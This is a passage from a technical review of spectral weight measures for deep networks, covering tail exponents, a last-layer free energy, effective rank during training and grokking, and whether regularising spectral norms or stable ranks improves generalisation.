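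The test was also fairly easy. In the three series whose layers Martin and colleagues examined one by one, the shallowest network was the least accurate and the deepest the most accurate, so counting layers would probably have ranked the models well too. A perfect ranking of four models is weak evidence, since a random ordering has a 1 in 24 chance of being correct.

The language models GPT and GPT2-small have the same architecture and number of layers, but OpenAI trained GPT2-small on more and better text. The log norms and the weighted α were nevertheless lower for GPT, which wrongly ranks it as the better model. Its weighted α was 7.01, compared with 9.62 for GPT2-small and 7.17 for GPT2-xl, the largest model in the series. Martin and colleagues attribute this to "scale collapse", in which some layers of a poorly trained model have unusually small norms. The average α correctly favoured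 GPT2-small, whose layers all had exponents of at most 6, while many of GPT's were far higher.

Martin and colleagues therefore recommend the weighted α for ranking well-trained models in a series, and the average α for detecting poorly trained ones. This is a reasonable practical guide, but it requires knowing in advance whether a model is well trained, which is part of what the measures are supposed to reveal. They also advise caution when comparing very different architectures, because the pattern of α across layers depends on the design. In VGG networks, α rises from about 2 to 5 through the convolutional layers. In the deepest ResNet it stays near 2 almost to the end, and in DenseNets it varies erratically up to about 8.

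### When depth and training settings both vary

In their post-mortem, Martin and Mahoney tested the measures on networks from the 2020 competition, 96 trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 on images of house numbers. The networks came in groups, and those within a group had the same depth and differed only in settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay.

In every group, a lower average α went with higher test accuracy, as the theory predicts. The log spectral norm tended to rise with accuracy, contrary to what norm-based bounds suggest. When Martin and Mahoney pooled the house-number networks of all depths, both trends reversed, an example of Simpson's paradox. Suppose α falls from 3.0 to 2.8 as accuracy rises from 90% to 91% among shallow networks, and from 4.0 to 3.8 as accuracy rises from 94% to 95% among deep ones. Then α falls as accuracy rises at each depth, but the deep networks have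 both higher α and higher accuracy, so the pooled correlation is positive.

The weighted α avoided the reversal. Martin and Mahoney explain that its norm part captures differences in depth and its α part captures differences in training settings. This explanation fits the data, but they proposed the average α as a measure of model quality only after first looking at these networks, so the experiment was not an independent test. The two parts also overlap. In one CIFAR-10 group, τ between α and the log spectral norm was 0.91 in magnitude, and α ranked the networks in nearly the reverse order of their spectral norms.

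### Correcting for the shape of the matrix

The edges of the Marchenko–Pastur spectrum depend on γ, so α depends on a layer's proportions as well as its training. When applied to the upper half of the spectrum, the Hill formula gives an α of about 2.1 for an untrained 1,024×1,024 matrix and about 3.5 for an untrained 4,096×1,024 matrix. The second value is higher because the squared singular values are closer together, which makes the tail look steeper.

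Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, give the example of the 512×100 last layer of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, which the usual methods can wrongly classify as poorly trained. Their correction, FARMS, slides a window over each matrix to cut out submatrices that all have the same proportions, pools their squared singular values, and fits a single α to them. With square windows, for instance, a 4,096×1,024 matrix becomes four or more 1,024×1,024 blocks, and an untrained layer gets the same α whatever its original shape. For convolutional layers, FARMS fits α to several groups of submatrices and averages the results.

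Hu and colleagues mainly tested FARMS by using α to decide how many weights to remove from each layer of a language model. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. After one method removed 80% of the weights of LLaMA-7B, perplexity was 96.0 with the ordinary α and 79.4 with the corrected one. After a cruder method removed 70% of the weights of LLaMA-13B, the figures were 2,029 and 414. Both models were still badly damaged, but the improvement suggests that the corrected α contains some useful information about individual layers. These results are only indirect evidence about whether α can predict how well whole networks generalise.

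### A free energy computed from the last layer

In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) tried to give spectral measures a statistical basis. They separate the last weight matrix from the earlier layers, which turn each input into a list of features. Suppose we keep the trained features and draw the last layer's weights at random from a Gaussian. The marginal likelihood is the probability of obtaining the training outputs, averaged over these random weights. If it is high, the features make the correct outputs easy to produce. The free energy is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so lower is better.

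Normally this calculation requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues assume that the network fits its training outputs exactly and that its last matrix W is the smallest one that does so with the given features. Under these conditions, W contains enough information to compute the free energy, apart from terms that are the same for all models trained on the same data. If W has m outputs, and A and G are the arithmetic and geometric means of its m squared singular values, the remaining part is

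F = ½ [cA − ln G + ln(2π/c)],

where c sets the scale of the random weights. The term cA penalises large weights, which are improbable under the Gaussian. The term −ln G rewards them, because features that need large weights can produce a narrower range of other outputs, which makes the observed ones more probable.

The value of c that minimises F is 1/A, and at this scale

F = ½ ln(A/G) + 1.42.

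The measure is then the log ratio of the two means, apart from constants. For the 4×4 identity, both means are 1 and the log ratio is 0. The lopsided matrix has squared singular values of 3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so A is 1, G is 0.58 and the log ratio is 0.55. For the single-direction matrix, G is zero and the ratio is infinite. Unlike the stable rank, this measure is very sensitive to the smallest singular values.

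A matrix whose singular values are all equal has the lowest possible value, and it has no tail. To connect the free energy with heavy tails, Wilson and colleagues modelled trained spectra with a family of curves that includes the Marchenko–Pastur curve as a limiting case. They call the ratio of the curve's two parameters its heaviness, and for a given shape, one value of this ratio is best. At that value, the free energy keeps falling as the spectrum approaches Marchenko–Pastur, but they argue that networks that fit complicated data cannot get that close to randomness. The theory therefore supports an optimal heaviness but does not show that a heavier tail is better in general.

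Like α, the free energy depends on the proportions of the matrix. The log ratio is about 1 for an untrained 1,024×1,024 matrix and 0.14 for an untrained 4,096×1,024 one. Models with more features for the same number of outputs therefore start with a lower value, which could explain some of the correlation with accuracy.

### How well the free energy predicts accuracy

Wilson and colleagues report three main Spearman correlations between the free energy and test accuracy: −0.71 for image classifiers from the torchvision library, −0.66 for the Pythia language models and −0.77 for the Qwen3.5 language models.

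The two language-model results each come from only six models. About 18% of random orderings of six models give a correlation at least as strong as 0.66 in either direction, and about 10% give one at least as strong as 0.77. Larger models in such families are also usually more accurate, so model size alone might predict accuracy better. For language models, Wilson and colleagues had to use a second version of the formula, and their theory does not justify using that version to compare models with different numbers of features.

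The image result leaves out vision transformers and models that use dropout just before the last layer, and the measure failed on both. Wilson and colleagues suggest that dropout prevents the last layer from developing complex correlations, and that splitting a vision transformer into features and a last layer may be too crude. The table compares the free energy with the older measures, again using Spearman's ρ.

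| Image classifiers | Free energy | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Weighted α | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, weights from the 2021 study | 0.48 | −0.88 | −0.89 | −0.87 | 0.54 |
| ResNets only, weights from the 2021 study | −0.90 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.70 |
| Models without dropout or transformers, 2026 weights | −0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| ResNets only, 2026 weights | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
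| Models with dropout | 0.00 | −0.42 | −0.66 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.31 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

Wilson and colleagues reproduced the success of norms and the weighted α on the older weights, but not on the weights that torchvision offered in May 2026. The pooled correlations turned positive, partly because the newer collection includes more architectures. But the correlation for the weighted α also weakened among the ResNets alone, from −1.00 to −0.20. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have since tuned the weights so thoroughly that the weights are in some sense over-regularised. Whatever the cause, the 2021 correlations seem to have depended on how people trained the models at the time.

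The free energy was still accurate on the newer ResNets, but there is no comparable test of whether it will remain accurate when training methods change again.

### The tuned scale

Wilson and colleagues also followed networks during training, where the correlations were even stronger. The correlation between the free energy and the test loss was 0.93 and 0.98 for two ResNet50 runs, and 0.99 and 0.97 for Pythia models with 1 billion and 12 billion weights. For these curves they fixed c at 1/A*, where A* is the mean squared singular value at the point in training with the lowest test error, so choosing c requires test data.

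For image classifiers, this choice builds much of the answer into the measure. If r is A/A*, the free energy becomes

F = ½ [r − ln r + ln(A/G) + ln 2π].

The part r − ln r is smallest at r = 1, and r is 1 by construction at the point with the lowest test error. Its value is 1.31 at r = 2, 1 at r = 1 and 1.19 at r = ½. If the weights shrink throughout training, as they did in these networks, this part falls until the best point and then rises, as the test error does when a network overfits. When Wilson and colleagues instead used the optimal c at each point, which leaves only the log ratio, the correlation for image classifiers was very poor. Both choices worked for the language models, so those results are harder to dismiss. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that c needs tuning afterwards and hope to find a way to predict it.

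### Replacing layers

Mason-Williams and colleagues reject measures based only on the weights. In their 100 small networks, the effect of resetting a layer to its initial weights depended heavily on the layer. Resetting one of the third to fifth layers lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. Resetting the second or sixth lowered it by six or seven points, and resetting the first lowered it by 40. Replacing any layer with fresh random weights from the same distribution reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing.

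No measure based on singular values could have predicted this difference, because initial and fresh random weights come from the same distribution and so have similar spectra. Across the two kinds of replacement, the correlation between α and accuracy was −0.05. The initial weights work better because the other layers trained alongside them and adapted to their particular singular vectors.

The pattern was similar in larger models. With random replacements of single layers, the average correlation between α and performance was 0.01 for ResNet34, −0.04 for a vision transformer, −0.04 for GPT-2 and −0.13 for GPT-2 Large. Pythia-1B predicted 47.7% of the next tokens correctly. Resetting one of its attention matrices to its initial weights typically left accuracy at about 42%, even though the matrix's α rose far above 6.

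The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence against α than they appear. If they compare repeated random replacements of the same layer, as the averages over layers suggest, then α varies only by chance among them, and we would expect a correlation near zero even if α measured training perfectly. A high α for a replaced layer is also correct in the sense that the layer is untrained. The experiments show that a network may not need every layer to be trained, and that α cannot identify which layers need to be.

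Martin and colleagues' main claim was about averages over whole networks after ordinary training, so replacing one layer tests it only weakly. In the small networks, the average α was about 4.2. If the fourth layer's α rises from 4.1 to 9.0, the median for an untrained layer of its size, the average rises to about 5.0. Restoring the layer's initial weights lowers accuracy by 1.4 points, so the average moves in the right direction. Fresh random weights raise the average by the same amount but lower accuracy by 87 points. A rise in average α can therefore indicate a loss of accuracy without indicating its size.

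The same objection applies to the free energy. Replacing the last layer's singular vectors with random ones would ruin the predictions without changing F. Wilson and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the last layer is the smallest matrix that fits the training outputs, and a scrambled matrix does not fit them. The spectrum is informative only if training has matched the singular vectors to the data, a condition that their derivation makes explicit and the work on α leaves vague.

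### Training with a fixed spectrum

Mason-Williams and colleagues' other experiments are more directly relevant to whole networks. They gave every layer a spectrum with a chosen α and kept it fixed, so that training could change only the singular vectors. They trained ten networks for each of three ranges of α: 2 to 6, 10 to 12, and 18 to 20. Test accuracy on handwritten digits was similar for all three, at 90.2% for the highest range. An α between 2 and 6 is therefore not necessary for reasonable performance, at least on this easy task. Ordinary networks reached 96.8%, so fixing the spectrum itself reduced accuracy.

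A related experiment started with all singular values at 1 and varied which parts of each matrix were trained. Accuracy was 95.5% when only the singular vectors were trained, 37.2% when only the singular values were trained, and 97.5% when both were. Most of what these networks learned was in the singular vectors, which do not affect α or the free energy.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also varied α at the start of ordinary training. Networks that started with a high α tended to finish with a high one, and those above 6 still learned the task. Networks that started with an α between 1 and 3 failed to learn it. They conclude that published models have an α between 2 and 6 partly because developers use similar initial weights.

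These results are good evidence that α does not cause good generalisation. But α might still predict it, because a by-product of training can indicate how well the training went if the models being compared were trained in similar ways. The updated torchvision weights test prediction more directly, since they come from ordinary training of complete networks. Neither α nor the weighted α ranked those models correctly, even among ResNets.

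## Effective rank during training and in language models

Like the tail exponent, the effective rank of a weight matrix does not depend on the matrix's overall scale. Researchers often read a falling effective rank as a sign that a network is converging to a simpler solution. Theory gives reasons to expect effective rank to fall when training uses weight decay, and small networks that learn arithmetic can end up with matrices of very low rank. In language models, however, a higher effective rank in the output matrix usually goes with better predictions, although most of that relationship disappears after accounting for model size and training settings.

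### Why weight decay lowers the rank

For a single training example, the gradient of a fully connected layer's weights has rank 1. Each entry is one input value times the error signal of one unit, so every row is a multiple of the same input vector. A training step on a batch of b examples therefore adds a matrix of rank at most b to the weights.

This alone does not make the weights low-rank, because the random initial weights already have full rank and thousands of small updates can add up to full rank too. *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) makes this point for two-layer ReLU networks and proves that the weights become low-rank when training also uses weight decay.

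Weight decay matters because it makes old updates fade. If each step shrinks the weights by a fraction s, an update from n steps ago keeps only (1 − s)ⁿ of its size. With s = 0.001, less than 1% of it is left after 5,000 steps. The matrix is then close to the sum of its recent updates, and n updates have a combined rank of at most bn. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, turned this into a theorem. After enough training, a fully connected layer's matrix differs by at most a fraction ε of its own norm from some matrix with a rank of at most

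b · ln(2/ε) / s.

The theorem assumes that training uses stochastic gradient descent with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay, and that the weight norm barely changes between steps late in training. It makes no assumptions about the data or the width of the network. For a convolutional layer, the limit also grows with the number of image patches that the kernel covers.

Since s is proportional to the learning rate and the strength of weight decay, raising either should lower the rank, as should using smaller batches. Galanti and colleagues confirmed all three predictions on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and other classifiers. They measured rank by counting the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest one. Without weight decay, batch size had little effect on the rank.

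The limit is very loose. For a layer of width 10,000, trained with six examples per step and s = 0.0016, it is about 7,100 at ε = 0.3. With 128 examples per step, s = 0.0001 and ε = 0.1, it is 3.8 million, far more than the rank any ordinary layer could have. The theorem explains whether changing a training setting raises or lowers the rank, but not how low the rank gets.

Among classifiers that fitted all their training images, those trained with smaller batches had lower rank and higher test accuracy. But smaller batches may improve accuracy for other reasons, and Galanti and colleagues describe the effect of low rank on generalisation as marginal.

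### Low rank from depth

Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, derived low rank from depth rather than from the training steps. They considered the network with the smallest total weight norm among networks of a given depth that fit the data exactly.

Suppose a network with k layers fits the data and each of its layers has a Frobenius norm of at most M. A deeper network with K layers can compute the same function by passing the result through extra layers of one unit each. Spreading the scale evenly over all K layers shows that the smallest-norm network has a Frobenius norm of at most M^(k/K) in every layer. The spectral norms must still average at least 1 if some input of length 1 has to produce an output of at least 1. For k = 3, M = 10 and K = 30, the Frobenius norms are at most 1.26, so the typical stable rank is at most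 about 1.26², or 1.6. For K = 300, it is at most about 1.05.

This version of the theorem covers networks with a single positive output. In the version for two-class problems, the typical stable rank approaches a limit of at most 2. Both versions describe the smallest-norm solution, which training may not reach.

Without a norm penalty or much depth, gradient descent can miss low-rank solutions. Timor and colleagues studied a two-layer network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, trained on two examples. A first layer of rank 1 can fit almost any such pair of examples. But they proved that if the inputs point more than 90° apart and the targets point in different directions, training from small initial weights in very small steps never ends at a rank-1 first layer that fits the data. In 288 runs on one such pair, 79 reached negligible loss, and none of those ended with a stable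 rank close to 1.

Larger networks generally behave as the weight-decay argument predicts. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that stronger weight decay lowered the effective rank in networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. Very strong decay shrank the weights until the networks stopped working. The thesis also reports that the middle layers had higher effective ranks in networks trained on random labels than in networks trained on true labels. This is some of the best evidence that low rank reflects structure in the data, since a network can reuse a few directions for many examples only if the examples have something in common.

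### Grokking

Alethea Power and colleagues reported grokking, a delayed form of generalisation, in 2022. A network fits its training data early, performs badly on test data for a long time, and then improves rapidly. The standard example is modular addition, where sums start again from zero at a fixed number, so if that number is 97, 60 + 50 gives 13. Because the network fits the training data well before it generalises, researchers can check whether the rank falls during memorisation or generalisation.

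In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a one-layer transformer and a network with one hidden layer on this task. They measured the effective rank of the transformer's feed-forward input matrix and of the other network's first layer.

| | Transformer | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy reaches 95% | step 6,500 to 21,000 | about step 12,600 |
| Effective rank before that | falls to a plateau, then starts a second fall | rises slightly, from 115 to 116 |
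| Start of the fall linked to grokking | about 1,900 steps before 95% | about 6,400 steps after 95% |
| Size of that fall | 60% | 10% |

Every transformer that grokked fitted its training data within 250 steps. Effective rank first fell to a plateau because strong weight decay was erasing the random initial weights, and this happened whether or not the network later generalised. The second fall began when test accuracy was about 34% and was steepest about 900 steps after accuracy reached 95%. In seven transformers that memorised the data but never generalised, effective rank fell by only 15–23% over the same part of training.

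Lower rank accompanied generalisation, and Mehendale and Chopra tested whether it was the cause. They limited the rank of the feed-forward matrix from the start by writing it as a product of two thinner matrices. This factorisation changes training even when the rank is unrestricted, so they compared the results with a product that allowed full rank. The final solution needed only about 13 directions, but a limit of 32 did not speed up grokking (14,350 steps on average, against 14,100), and tighter limits made it slower or less reliable. Limiting the rank of the embedding matrix, which turns each number into a vector, stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. A network may need more directions during training than its final solution uses.

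The role of weight decay also depends on the network. In a similar transformer and a 12-layer network for handwritten digits, the thesis found that neither grokking nor low rank appeared without enough weight decay. The network with one hidden layer grokked at almost the same time with or without weight decay. Its rank later fell by 14.9% without weight decay, compared with 0.5% under the strongest weight decay tested. Late in training, its largest singular values kept growing while the others stayed about the same, and weight decay restrained that growth. Effective rank can therefore fall because a few directions have become stronger, without any loss of the others.

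The number of directions a network needs also depends on what must be preserved. After this network generalised, Mehendale and Chopra found that the number needed to keep 99% of its test accuracy had dropped from 110 to 65. But keeping its outputs within 10% of their original values still took 122 of the 128 directions. The margins had grown, so the outputs could change more before any prediction changed.

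### Values taken at the jump

The thesis reported that the rank fell at the same time as the jump in test accuracy. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) disputes this and warns against treating the rank at the jump as a property of the finished network. Truong trained networks on modular arithmetic for up to 200,000 steps while holding the total weight norm at various fixed levels. In the networks that grokked fastest on addition, the effective rank of the embedding matrix was about 50 at the jump and about 7 at the end. Across the norm levels, the rank at the jump was typically three to five times its final value. It took at least 10,000 more steps to settle, about as long as the networks had needed to reach the jump.

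Networks with similar effective ranks early in training can also develop differently. At the jump, networks at two norm levels had effective ranks of 46 and 48. The one at 46 never fully generalised and its rank ended at 42, while the other did generalise and its rank fell to 12.

For transformers trained to convergence, the overestimate was smaller, at 1.3 to 1.5 times. The timing also depended on layer normalisation, which rescales the activations of each example. Without it, 87% of the fall in rank came before the jump, compared with only 25% with it, although this comparison used few random seeds. Even a rank measured late in training may not be final, since some networks held a rank of about 22 after the jump and then dropped to about 4 much later.

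Truong's delay is much longer than the 900 steps in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, but Truong recorded when the embedding's rank came close to its final value, whereas Mehendale and Chopra recorded when the feed-forward matrix's rank fell fastest. Truong also computed the effective rank from squared singular values, which gives lower numbers. Both found that much of the fall came after the jump. A fall 900 steps after the jump could easily look simultaneous with it on a plot of a whole training run.

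### The output matrix of language models

A language model's output matrix, or unembedding matrix, converts the last layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 models in the style of OLMo, an openly documented family of language models. The models had 4 to 75 million non-embedding weights and were trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens. Their output matrices had 50,304 rows, one per vocabulary token, and 64 to 768 columns.

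Models with higher effective rank generally had lower loss on text like the training data, with a Spearman correlation of −0.70. Model size explains much of this. Under one standard setting, effective rank rose from 49% of its maximum in the 4-million-weight model to 74% at 28 million and 85% at 75 million, while loss fell from 6.68 to 4.97 and then 4.62. After controlling for size and all the training settings, the correlation was only −0.13 in the main analysis and −0.26 in another. Adding effective rank did not improve a prediction based on model size, computation and amount of text.

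Models of equal size show the same weakness. Some of the 28-million-weight models had a loss near 5 with an effective rank of 40% of the maximum, and others reached about the same loss at 80%. The rank depended more clearly on the training settings:

| Change in training | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | rises | falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | rises | rises in the smallest models, can fall in larger ones |
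| Higher learning rate | changes little | falls in small models, rises in large ones |
| Final learning rate at 10% of its peak instead of 0–1% | rises | rises |
| More training text | rises | falls |

Only the last row supports the idea that a higher rank means a better model, and batch size confounds that result. Kulkarni and colleagues used larger batches for larger amounts of text to keep the number of training steps manageable, and larger batches raise the rank by themselves.

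Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that common tokens dominate small batches and repeatedly push many rows of the output matrix in similar directions. Larger batches average over more text, which makes the updates more balanced. An untrained matrix of this shape has nearly equal singular values, so its effective rank is above 99% of the maximum. A high effective rank after training can therefore also mean that training has changed the matrix little.

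The one clear drawback of low rank appeared after Kulkarni and colleagues stored the weights at lower precision to save memory. The models with the lowest ranks lost the most accuracy. Before this step, some of the smallest models had predicted text well despite a very low rank. Rank also did not reliably predict the results of fine-tuning on computer code. Kulkarni and colleagues advise against stopping a training run just because its effective rank is falling.

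### The late decline of small Pythia models

The smaller Pythia models, with up to 160 million weights, get worse at predicting text towards the end of training. Earlier studies attributed this decline to the low rank of the models' output matrices, since the two appeared together.

To test this, Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-weight model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M, except that each layer applied its attention and feed-forward steps one after the other instead of in parallel. Pythia-14M's loss rose late in training as its effective rank dropped sharply, but the new model showed neither change. A second version, trained on less text with smaller batches, ended with a much lower effective rank, but its loss did not rise.

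So low rank alone does not produce the decline, at least in a model this small. The second version is weaker evidence than the first, because it was trained on less text and might have declined later. Its rank also fell gradually, whereas Pythia's fell abruptly. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect the parallel layers, and they note that Pythia-14M's output matrix had a much larger spectral norm. Runaway growth in a few directions could explain both the falling rank and the rising loss, but no experiment has tested this.

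### Muon and AdamW

All 108 models used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. A newer optimiser, Muon, takes the averaged gradient UΣVᵀ of a weight matrix and applies approximately UVᵀ, so every direction gets a step of the same size. If the gradient's singular values are 10, 1 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far along the first direction as along the third, while Muon moves them equally far along all three. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large language models trained with Muon.

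Muon also limits the largest singular value when training uses weight decay. If each step adds an update whose singular values are all η and weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction s, no singular value can stay above η/s. With η = 0.001 and s = 0.0001, the limit is 10. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) compared the attention matrices of a LLaMA model with half a billion weights when trained with Muon and with AdamW, and found that only Muon regularised their singular values.

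An optimiser that preserves rank does not always give better predictions. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a small language model trained on Shakespeare kept its stable rank under Muon and lost much of it under AdamW, and Muon gave the lower validation loss. On CIFAR-10, AdamW gave the better result with a small vision transformer of matching design and training budget. AdamW had not collapsed the rank there, so Muon had less rank loss to prevent. The experiments were small, with three runs per optimiser.

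*Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) tried to separate the effects by equalising only the singular values above or below a threshold. Most of the improvement in the structure of the weights came from equalising the large ones. Under AdamW, by contrast, layers that started at zero gained rank slowly and were still gaining it when training ended, so a low rank in such a layer may only mean that it has not trained for long enough.

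### When lower rank goes with a better model

The task probably explains part of the difference between the two patterns. The transformers that learned modular addition represented numbers with about four frequencies, each of which takes two directions, a sine and a cosine, so they should need about eight directions. Three of the four matrices that Mehendale and Chopra analysed needed between 7.7 and 8.8 on average to preserve accuracy. Most other directions served only to memorise training examples. Language has no such short description, and the thesis suggests that a language model may have to memorise facts about rare words, which could make a low-rank solution impossible.

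The effect of low rank also depends on the layer. If an output matrix has rank 10, the scores for all 50,304 tokens are combinations of only ten fixed patterns, which severely limits the predictions a model can make. A matrix inside the network doesn't have to distinguish between tens of thousands of tokens. Kulkarni and colleagues studied only the output matrix, so their results don't contradict the thesis's finding that the rank of most matrices in its language model fell during training.

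Another difference is whether the model fits all its data. Once a network has fitted every training example, the gradients become small and weight decay can remove directions that the predictions no longer depend on. A language model trained on billions of tokens rarely reaches that point, and new text keeps adding to many directions. Galanti and colleagues' theorem gives no useful limit here, because even the smallest batches in the 108-model study contained 65,536 tokens, each contributing an update of rank 1, so a single step could fill all 768 directions. The theorem also does not cover AdamW.

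This may explain why weight decay lowers the rank in some networks and raises it in others. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 4, 1, 1 and 1, which give an effective rank of 3.2. If the data no longer support two of the weaker directions, weight decay shrinks them towards zero and the effective rank falls to 1.6. If all four directions remain in use but the strongest is growing too fast, weight decay might hold it at 2, which raises the effective rank to 3.8.

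These explanations fit the results, but the studies also differ in optimiser, model size and the exact definition of rank. A more direct test would be to train language models repeatedly on a small collection of text until they fit it completely, tracking the rank of the inner and output matrices separately. If fitting the data is what matters, stronger weight decay should start to lower the rank of the inner matrices at about the time the models fit the text completely.

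## What happens when training is made to lower the measures

A measure can correlate with good generalisation without causing it, as the experiments with a fixed tail exponent suggested. A more direct test is to change the measure and see whether generalisation changes too. Researchers have penalised spectral norms, limited stable ranks and set margins to chosen values. Test accuracy often rose by a few percentage points, but these interventions also changed how the networks trained. In one experiment, two networks with the same margins differed by 46 points in test accuracy. Recent theorems connect small weights with simple functions, but they concern the smallest weights that could compute a function, and a trained network's weights may be much larger.

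### Lowering spectral norms

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added a penalty to the training loss that is proportional to the sum of the layers' squared spectral norms. Its gradient for one layer is proportional to σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, so each step shrinks only the matrix's strongest direction, whereas weight decay shrinks all of them. One round of power iteration per training step was enough to keep track of that direction. They compared test accuracy with small batches of 64 images and large ones of 4,096:

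| Network and dataset | Batch size | No penalty | Weight decay | Spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8% | 89.7% | 90.4% |
| | 4,096 | 85.8% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 62.6% | 67.2% | 66.9% |
| | 4,096 | 59.7% | 61.8% | 64.0% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5% | 71.8% | 70.9% |
| | 4,096 | 63.9% | 67.1% | 69.7% |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 72.4% | 72.3% | 73.5% |
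| | 4,096 | 68.6% | 68.9% | 69.7% |

With large batches, the spectral penalty beat weight decay every time, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. With small batches, each penalty did better twice. Yoshida and Miyato used one strength of weight decay throughout, so a stronger setting might have narrowed the difference at large batches.

They also report smaller generalisation gaps, but these are hard to use because they defined the gap as the smallest difference between training and test accuracy at any point after test accuracy had passed a threshold. For the DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with large batches, this gives a gap of 5.1 points under the spectral penalty. That figure comes from partway through training, before the network had fitted its data. Every network ended with a training accuracy above 95%, so the final gap must have been about 25 points.

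Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, imposed strict limits instead of a penalty. A Lipschitz bound is a proved limit on how much a change in the input can change the output. The product of the spectral norms is such a bound for a plain ReLU network. After each training step, they reduced any singular value above a chosen cap, usually by applying a polynomial to all the singular values at once. They measured matrices with a version of the spectral norm that corrects for their shape.

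Two small CIFAR-10 classifiers, a capped network trained with Muon and a network trained with AdamW and weight decay, both had a test accuracy of about 45%. The capped network's Lipschitz bound was 15.2, about 500 times lower than the other network's 7,618.8. The capped network was also more robust to images altered to fool it, and robustness is the property that a Lipschitz bound concerns most directly.

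The cost was higher in a language model with 145 million weights:

| Cap on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| Standard model, no cap | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The capped models had no layer normalisation, and the same design diverged during training without caps. The bound of 10²⁶⁴ bears little relation to what the model does. Its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model.

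These runs used only part of a collection of about 10 billion tokens, so they probably repeated little text and had almost no generalisation gap. They show how much low spectral norms worsen the fit and improve stability, but not whether low norms reduce overfitting.

### Lowering ranks

The PAC-Bayes formula multiplies the squared spectral norms by the sum of the stable ranks. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (Sanyal, Torr and Dokania, 2019) therefore controls both. Its method divides each matrix by its spectral norm, which sets the largest singular value to 1, and then shrinks the others by a common factor until the stable rank is no higher than a target. For the 4×4 identity and a target of 2, the singular values become 1, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.58. The rank stays at 4 and the effective rank falls only to 3.87, because the method makes one direction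 dominate without removing the others.

The target stable rank was 30% or 50% of the matrix's smaller dimension. In an untrained layer with 3×3 kernels and equal numbers of input and output channels, the weight matrix with one row per output channel has a stable rank of about 56% of that dimension. The 30% target is about half the untrained value.

On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer residual network reached 72.4% test accuracy with ordinary training, 71.5% with normalised spectral norms, and 73.2% with limited stable rank as well. The last two networks have the same spectral norms, so the 1.7-point difference between them comes from the other singular values. The result also held when Sanyal and colleagues stopped each network at 99% training accuracy, so a poorer fit to the training data in the limited networks can't explain it.

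The effect on random labels was much larger. After 50 passes over randomly labelled CIFAR-100 images, a wide residual network had a training error of 1.2% with ordinary training, 17.2% with normalised spectral norms and 29.0% with the stricter limit on stable rank. Sanyal and colleagues interpret this as less memorisation. But they stopped the runs after a fixed number of passes, so the constrained networks may only have memorised more slowly.

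Memorising fewer random labels also did not guarantee better predictions on real ones. Sanyal and colleagues again found less memorisation of random labels with the 110-layer network and the same low learning rate. When they trained on true labels with weight decay, test accuracy was 70.4% for ordinary training, 71.4% with normalised spectral norms and 70.6% with limited stable rank. Without weight decay, all three were close to 69%.

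Too strict a limit can raise test error. In AlexNet, an older and simpler classifier, the generalisation gap kept falling as the target was lowered, but test error was lowest at the 50% target and rose again below it. At 30%, training accuracy never exceeded 55% in one experiment, which left little room for a gap between training and test accuracy.

Yoshida and Miyato's penalty probably raised the stable rank instead of lowering it. It left matrices with fairly flat spectra, and lowering only the largest singular value raises the stable rank. Both methods improved accuracy in some settings, so neither a higher nor a lower stable rank can explain the improvement in general.

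DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, penalised the spectral entropy, which is the logarithm of the effective rank. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113. To track the networks' complexity, they dropped small singular values, rounded the remaining numbers to a coarse grid and compressed the result with an ordinary file-compression program. They searched for the smallest file for which the compressed network's training loss stayed within a set distance of the original network's.

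The file grew while a network memorised its examples and shrank as it generalised. Without regularisation, the networks did not generalise and their files did not shrink. Compressing the raw weights barely revealed this rise and fall, because most of the digits in a raw weight are noise from initialisation and training, which no program can compress.

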